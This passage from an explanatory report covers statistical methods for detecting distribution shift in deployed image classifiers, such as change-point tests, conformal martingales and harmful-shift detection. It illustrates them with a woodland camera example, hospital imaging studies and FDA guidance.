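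These attacks targeted the underlying score and ignored the smoothing. Stoica and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on ROSS, with five noisy copies, and it did less damage than the ordinary attack. They argue that noise makes it harder to find the best direction for an attack. But an attacker who knows about the smoothing can still use the ordinary attack, so a good adaptive attack should do at least as much damage. The weaker result suggests that their search was incomplete, and a better search could lower the AUROCs in the table.

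## How is a confidence monitor run on a deployed classifier?

The operator of a confidence monitor must choose which scores count as normal, how many new images to compare with them, how often to test, and what to do after an alarm. Most of the published evidence on these choices comes from simulations in which researchers replay stored images to a classifier as if they were new.

### Reference scores and windows

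When the woodland camera is installed, its operator runs the classifier on a few thousand of the camera's own pictures and stores the confidence scores. These pictures should cover everything the operator accepts as normal, such as night, rain and falling leaves. If they all came from two weeks in July, a misty October morning could look like a fault. A biologist should also label some of the pictures, because most accuracy estimators start from the classifier's known accuracy on normal images.

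The operator should keep the scores for as long as the monitor runs. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitoring platform at two hospital trusts in the UK's National Health Service. The platform kept raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted one trust's data too late, so they could report on images and classifier outputs only for the other trust.

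The reference can stay fixed or move forward in time. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used a moving reference and compared chest X-rays from one 30-day period with those from an earlier 30-day period. They left 30 days between the two so that the same patients were less likely to appear in both. A moving reference adjusts to seasonal changes, but it can hide a slow decline. If average confidence fell by 0.005 a month, periods that start two months apart would differ by only 0.01, while a fixed reference would show a fall of 0.06 after a year. An operator can use both, but this requires more tests.

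As with any batch test, a larger window of recent images makes smaller changes detectable but takes longer to fill. In one simulation, Kore and colleagues replaced part of the new X-rays with images of men only. With 4,000 images in each set, their test detected the change once they replaced 40% of the new images. With 500 in each set, it did not detect the change at any level they tried. A large hospital might take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one could need months. When the pandemic reduced the number of patients, Kore and colleagues lengthened the window until it contained 500 images.

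The smallest change a monitor can detect also depends on the classifier. In *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers*, Ackerman, Raz and colleagues (2021) left one class out of the training data, then mixed images of that class into new windows. They looked for the smallest share of these images that a test on the confidence scores detected in at least half of the simulations.

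| Classifier | Accuracy | Smallest share detected, average | Range over left-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| neural network, MNIST | 99% | 1.1% | 1% to 2% |
| logistic regression, MNIST | 92% | 4.0% | 2% to 7% |
| neural network, CIFAR-10 | 75% | 8.4% | 6% to 14% |

The CIFAR-10 average excludes the network trained without cars, which never raised an alarm however many car images the researchers added, probably because it labelled them "truck" with its usual confidence. Separate tests for each predicted label rarely did better than a single test on all the scores.

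### Why repeated tests need correction

A monitor that tests hourly runs 8,760 tests a year, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per test produces about 88 false alarms a year.

| Schedule | False alarms in a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| hourly | 88 | almost 100% |
| daily | 3.7 | 97% |
| weekly | 0.5 | 41% |

*(At a false-alarm rate of 1%. The last column assumes that the tests use independent images.)*

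The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to use a stricter threshold. An hourly test that should raise one false alarm a year needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.011% per test. With windows of 100 images, this raises the alarm threshold of KS(conf) from a gap of 0.16 to 0.22. The monitor then needs about 1.8 times as many images to detect a gap of a given size.

Another remedy is to wait for two alarms in a row. If hourly tests are independent and each has a 1% false alarm rate, the probability of two consecutive false alarms is 0.01%, or about one a year. This also lowers the detection rate, since a test that detects a shift 80% of the time does so twice in a row only 64% of the time.

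Neither calculation holds if the windows overlap. Ackerman and colleagues illustrated this in 2020 with 100 random numbers whose true average was zero. They tested whether the average differed from zero after the first 20 numbers, then again after each further number, for a total of 81 tests. At a nominal rate of 5% per test, the chance of at least one false alarm was 23%, whereas it would be 98.4% for 81 independent tests. Overlap therefore makes a false alarm less likely, but the chance is still far above the nominal 5%.

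### Change-point tests

A change-point test looks for the moment when a sequence of scores changed. After each new image, it splits the sequence into an earlier and a later part at every possible point and measures how much the two parts differ. If the largest difference exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and reports that split as the estimated time of the change. The operator does not have to choose a window size in advance, and the estimated time can help explain the alarm. For example, if confidence changed on Tuesday afternoon, the operator can check what happened to the camera then.

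The method controls false alarms through thresholds h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, one for each step. If W_t is the largest difference at step t, the thresholds satisfy

P(W_t > h_t | no change and no earlier alarm) = α

If the chance of a false alarm is a constant α at every image, the monitor raises one after 1/α images on average. It will therefore raise a false alarm eventually, even if the distribution never changes. By choosing α, the operator sets the average wait for a false alarm but does not limit the chance of one over the monitor's lifetime.

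In the 2020 paper, Ackerman and colleagues tested the method on simulated streams of 2,000 confidence scores from a simple classifier trained on all the handwritten digits except one. The first 1,000 scores came from images of those digits. Images of the missing digit then entered the stream, suddenly in some simulations and gradually in others. The researchers aimed for a 5% chance of an alarm before the change. A change-point test for any difference in distribution, based on the Cramér–von Mises statistic, came close to that, while a version that compares only average confidence reached about 10%. Ordinary tests repeated on every batch of 20 scores raised far more false alarms than intended. The change-point tests rarely missed a change, but they took longest to detect it when the new digit arrived gradually or made up only a quarter of the images.

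In the 2021 experiments, the change again came after 1,000 images, but the new images were photographs without digits. An ordinary test comparing each batch with the first raised a false alarm in 58% of the streams, compared with 16% for the change-point test on averages and 0.3% for the Cramér–von Mises version.

These streams are short. A 5% chance of a false alarm per 1,000 images is about one false alarm in 20,000 images. A woodland camera that takes 50 pictures a day would take 18,250 in a year, so its chance of at least one false alarm would be about 61%. The evaluation also counted a false alarm as four times as bad as a missed change, which may suit an operator who retrains after every alarm but not a hospital.

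### Conformal test martingales

A change-point test limits how often false alarms occur, while a conformal test martingale can limit the chance of ever raising one. The martingale's value is like the capital of a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

The monitor first converts each new score into its rank among all the scores so far, including the reference scores. If the images are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely, a new score is equally likely to have any rank. The monitor then bets on low ranks. In a simple version, it starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 whenever a score falls in the lower half of the ranking and by 0.5 otherwise. The two results are equally likely on normal images, so the average factor is 1 and the expected stake stays at 1.

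The monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20. Suppose it stops betting at that point. Its expected stake still cannot exceed 1, but every alarm leaves it with at least 20, so

20 × P(the stake ever reaches 20) ≤ 1

The chance of a false alarm is thus at most 5%, no matter how long the monitor runs or how often the operator checks it. To lower this limit to 1%, the operator would set the alarm level to 100.

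If the lens is foggy from the start and 80% of the scores fall in the lower half, the stake typically grows by a factor of 1.2 per image and reaches 20 after about 16 images. If the fog comes after 100 normal images, the stake has usually shrunk to less than a millionth of its starting value by then, because a gain of 50% followed by a loss of 50% leaves three quarters. Detection then takes about 94 foggy images. With smaller bets, which multiply the stake by 1.1 or 0.9, it takes about 63. The operator could also reset the stake to 1 every month, but each month would then have its own 5% chance of a false alarm.

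A bet on low ranks loses if confidence rises. To detect both rises and falls, the monitor can put half its stake on low ranks and half on high ones, and the 5% limit still applies to the total. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, mention a more elaborate method, WATCH, whose weighted conformal martingales can adapt to some changes and give more information about the cause of an alarm.

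### Detecting harmful shift as images arrive

The tests above respond to any change in the scores, including harmless ones. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that should raise an alarm only if errors have become too common. It builds on a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas for operators who receive true labels. That method computes a confidence sequence, a series of confidence intervals that, with high probability, all contain the true value. The operator can therefore check the interval after every image without causing extra false alarms. The method raises an alarm when the lower limit on the average error since deployment exceeds the upper limit on the normal error plus a tolerance.

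Because deployed images have no labels, Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to predict how large the classifier's error is on each image. The predictions can be poor, because the method only uses them to flag images that probably have a large error. Using labelled normal images, they choose the flagging threshold that catches the most large errors while at most 20% of flags are wrong. They note that another score related to error could replace the second model, such as the classifier's own probability if it is well calibrated. For the woodland camera, the monitor could flag images with low confidence.

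The test relies on a simple inequality:

share of wrong labels ≥ share flagged − share flagged although the label is right

The operator can count the flags on new images but cannot tell how many are mistaken, meaning that they fall on correctly labeled images. Amoukou and colleagues assume that mistaken flags are, on average, no more common than on normal images. Suppose the classifier mislabels 10% of normal images, and the monitor flags another 2% despite correct labels. If it flags 24% of images in use, at least 22% of the labels should be wrong. Allowing for uncertainty might lower this figure to 18% and raise the normal error rate to 12%. The 18% figure exceeds the alarm level of 17%, which is the 12% rate plus a tolerance of five points, so the monitor raises an alarm.

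If the assumption holds and the images are independent, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit the operator sets. But fog can break the assumption by lowering confidence on deer that the classifier still labels correctly. Mistaken flags then become more common, and the alarm may be false. The monitor also doesn't flag mistakes the classifier makes with high confidence, so it can miss a harmful shift even when the false-alarm guarantee holds.

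Averaging over the whole deployment also makes a monitor slower to react the longer it has run. Suppose the error rate is 10% for the first 10,000 images and then jumps to 30%. The average passes 15% only after another 3,333 images, which is 67 days for a camera that takes 50 a day. An operator can restart the average from time to time, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

#### Results

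Amoukou and colleagues illustrated the method on a single simulated stream of celebrity portraits, with a classifier that does badly on men with blond hair. After almost 5,000 random portraits, they showed it mostly blond men. Their test responded to the change only slightly later than a version that used the true errors. A simpler test, which averaged the predicted errors without thresholds, took much longer.

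The larger experiments used tabular data instead of images. Across thousands of artificial shifts, the new test detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. The simpler test detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On US census data from different states and years, the new test detected only 48% of harmful shifts, but 2% of its alarms were false. The simpler test detected 1% of harmful shifts. These experiments used a more sensitive variant of the new test, which compares only flagged errors. Its guarantee covers a rise in flagged errors, not in errors overall.

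### Video frames and bursts of pictures

These guarantees all fail if neighbouring images resemble each other, like the 20 nearly identical deer pictures mentioned earlier. If a window of 100 normal pictures consists of five such bursts, it holds about five independent scores, but the test sets its threshold as if it held 100.

With only five distinct scores, KS(conf) raises a false alarm in more than 99.9% of normal windows instead of 5%. The test on average confidence is less affected, raising a false alarm in about 36% of normal windows with the threshold from the dirty-lens example. The conformal test martingale also fails quickly. One badger with a low score that stays in view for eight frames multiplies the stake by 1.5⁸, or about 26, which is enough for an alarm.

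Similarity often fades gradually in a video. If the scores of neighbouring frames have a correlation r, those of frames two apart r², and so on, then for a long run of m frames

equivalent number of independent images ≈ m × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

With r = 0.9, 1,000 frames carry about as much information on average confidence as 53 independent images.

The easiest way to reduce the similarity between neighbouring images is to keep one picture per visit, or one video frame every few minutes. The operator can also set thresholds from whole stretches of normal footage instead of randomly chosen frames. For example, the operator can split a month of normal video into days, record each day's lowest average confidence, and set the threshold from those values, which already reflect the similarity between neighbouring frames. However, a month gives only about 30 values, which is too few to set a false-alarm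 rate as low as 1%.

### Evidence from hospital images

#### Chest X-rays during the pandemic

Kore and colleagues replayed 239,235 chest X-rays that a three-site hospital group in Ontario had taken between 2016 and 2020. Their classifier estimated the probability of each of 14 findings. They ran one test on a compressed version of the images, one on the classifier's 14 outputs (a form of black-box shift detection) and one on both together. To check for a shift during the pandemic, they compared 500 older images with 500 newer ones each time.

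The combined test detected the first wave of COVID-19 and also its end, though with a delay. The classifier's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients with a finding above those without it, hardly changed, so tracking accuracy this way would have missed a change that was obvious to radiologists. One reason may be that COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings the classifier could name, and the AUROC covers only those findings.

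For the pandemic, Kore and colleagues plotted only the combined test, so it is unclear how much the classifier's outputs contributed. In simulated changes to the patient mix, the outputs alone were almost as sensitive as the combination and generally more sensitive than the images alone. With 4,000 images, the combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. The researchers did not correct their results for repeated testing, so the study shows that the signal responded to a large change but does not establish how often it would have raised false alarms in daily use.

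#### Commercial classifiers in two NHS trusts

Luis and colleagues processed stored chest X-rays with two commercial products to simulate a deployment. For each finding, they used a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small pieces of evidence that an output has become more or less common. They first estimated the probability p of a positive output from the patient's age and sex. To detect a doubling of the odds, the chart then adds

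log(2 / (1 + p)) for a positive output and −log(1 + p) for a negative one

and never falls below zero. With p = 0.10, a positive output adds 0.60 and a negative one subtracts 0.095. On normal images, the subtractions outweigh the additions. If the odds double, the total tends to rise until it crosses the alarm limit. Luis and colleagues set each limit with 5,000 simulated sequences so that about 5% of sequences without a change crossed it.

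The outputs stayed stable for most findings, with few alarms. The study demonstrates that such a monitor can run inside a hospital, but it doesn't show that the monitor works, because there was no known change to detect. The few alarms could be due to chance. A product that reports ten findings, with separate charts for increases and decreases, has 20 charts. With a 5% false alarm rate for each chart, they would produce one false alarm on average. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the platform.

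#### Changes that do and do not matter

Badea and colleagues made controlled changes to chest X-rays, such as noise, blur and lower contrast, instead of monitoring a real stream of images. For two public classifiers, they compared windows of 200 images under 30 conditions. A test on the networks' features raised alarms in 97% of cases, while a test on five of the logits did so in 52%. On unchanged images, both tests had false-alarm rates of 3% to 7%.

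The higher figure does not make features the better signal. Badea and colleagues also moved the features in directions that the last layer ignores. If W holds the layer's weights and W·d = 0, then adding d to the features h leaves the logits unchanged, because W·(h + d) = W·h. The feature test raised an alarm in all six of these cases, even though every output stayed the same, and the logit test raised none. With two other networks, the researchers added a constant to the logits instead. The feature test detected none of these six changes, while the logit test detected the four larger ones.

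They also measured which signal best predicted the drop in the classifier's performance. The average change in the classifier's probabilities best predicted how much the Brier score would worsen. This score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the truth (1 or 0). The prediction's typical error was 0.007, compared with 0.015 for a guess based on other kinds of change. But the same signal did worse than that guess at predicting how much the classifier's AUROC would fall, which a feature signal predicted best. An operator should therefore decide which kind of error matters before choosing a signal.

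#### A documented deployment

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 of its own imaging programs, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most of them outline organs or process images rather than assign classes. The team tracks how often each program runs, how often it fails, what settings the scanners use and who the patients are, but the paper does not describe tracking confidence scores.

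These simple signals exposed several faults. The weekly count for one program fell to zero because someone had changed the description that scanners attach to a series of images, so the images no longer reached the program. A monitor based only on confidence would have had no scores to test. Another program, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, failed more and more often during 2024. The team traced this to large images with thin slices from a new type of CT scanner. Specialists took a median of 19 minutes per case when they received a finished outline and 44 minutes when they had to start from nothing.

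#### When the classifier reports no confidence

Some commercial products return only a label, with no confidence score. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) built a separate confidence score for one such product, which detects bleeding in the brain and is cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They trained five networks for the same task and counted how many agreed with the product on each of 2,919 stored head scans.

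| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| all five networks agreed | 1,479 | 138 |
| at least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

Flagging every disagreement would have caught 77% of the product's errors, but it would also have flagged 36% of its correct results. The 138 shared errors mostly involved very faint bleeding or structures that looked like blood. Training the full set of networks required 18,370 labelled scans, which a small hospital would struggle to supply. Fang and colleagues suggest tracking agreement over time to detect drift, but they tested agreement only on single scans.

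### Investigating an alarm

The Mayo Clinic's experience suggests checking the equipment first. The operator of the woodland camera should see whether pictures are still arriving, whether their number, size and format are normal, and whether anyone has replaced the camera or its software.

The operator then looks at some of the images. Ackerman and colleagues' method selects up to ten from ranges of confidence scores that have become more common since the estimated change. In many of their simulations, at least 60% of the selected images showed the new digit. Some of the ranges were at the top of the scale, so an operator who inspected only low-scoring images would have missed the images in those ranges.

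If the cause could affect accuracy, a biologist should label a random sample of new pictures. Suppose the normal accuracy was 92% and the operator tolerates a drop to 87%. If the classifier is right on 82 of 100 pictures, the 95% interval for its accuracy is about 74% to 90%, so the drop may still be acceptable. With 400 pictures and the same share correct, the interval is about 78% to 86%. This is entirely below 87%, which confirms that the drop is too large.

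The sample has to match the current stream. Kore and colleagues warn that an audit with a fixed composition can hide a loss of accuracy. Suppose the classifier is right on 95% of deer and 70% of badgers, and the biologist checks 90 deer and 10 badgers every month. The audit will give an accuracy of 92.5% even if nine in ten animals are now badgers and the true accuracy is 72.5%.

Operators also need to audit the classifier even when the monitor raises no alarm, because a classifier can make mistakes with high confidence. For systems that report healthy X-rays without a radiologist, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the system labeled normal.

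#### Choosing a response

The right response depends on what the investigation finds:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| camera or software fault | repair it and check the labels given since the fault began |
| harmless change, such as more deer | collect new reference scores |
| errors confined to one kind of image | send those images to a person, and retrain |
| accuracy too low in general | withdraw the classifier until a new version passes a test |

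The Mayo Clinic has used the last two. It stopped sending images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or slices thinner than 0.5 mm to the program that outlines arteries, and began work on a new model for those images. It also retired a program that outlined the prostate, after a technical change stopped images from reaching it and the team learned that an alternative was already in use.

Human review is a weaker safeguard if reviewers come to rely too much on the classifier. In the study by Luis and colleagues, readers accepted or rejected the products' results in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed stable at one trust but rose at the other. The researchers interpret the rise as a possible sign of growing automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily.

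After retraining, the operator has to collect new reference scores and set new thresholds. Someone also needs the authority to act on an alarm. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* (2026) recommends that a monitoring plan name an owner and include "stop rules", and warns that many institutions use AI without a lasting plan of this kind. For example, an operator could decide in advance to stop the classifier if audited accuracy falls below 80%, which avoids a dispute about the limit after an alarm.

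### Official guidance and software

In January 2025, the US FDA published nonbinding draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. According to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the FDA warns that performance can degrade in use and advises manufacturers to have a plan for detecting and responding to changes after release. The FDA also asks manufacturers to include the maintenance of performance over time in their risk assessments.

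Later that year, the FDA asked in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) which methods people already use to monitor such devices, including changes in their inputs and outputs, and what should trigger a closer assessment. The agency accepted comments until December 1, 2025, and stressed that the document was not guidance. It also noted that developers evaluate many devices mainly with retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The American College of Radiology offers more practical help. It runs Assess-AI, a service for monitoring performance in use, and a quality programme called ARCH-AI, according to *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (2026).

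An operator can run the tests with existing software. Ackerman and colleagues used the R package cpm in both of their papers; it provides the change-point tests and their thresholds. Luis and colleagues built their charts with the R tools qcc and racusum, and Kore and colleagues ran their batch tests with the CyclOps package. The software calculates thresholds from the assumptions it is given, so the operator still has to supply suitable reference scores and account for the similarity between neighbouring images.
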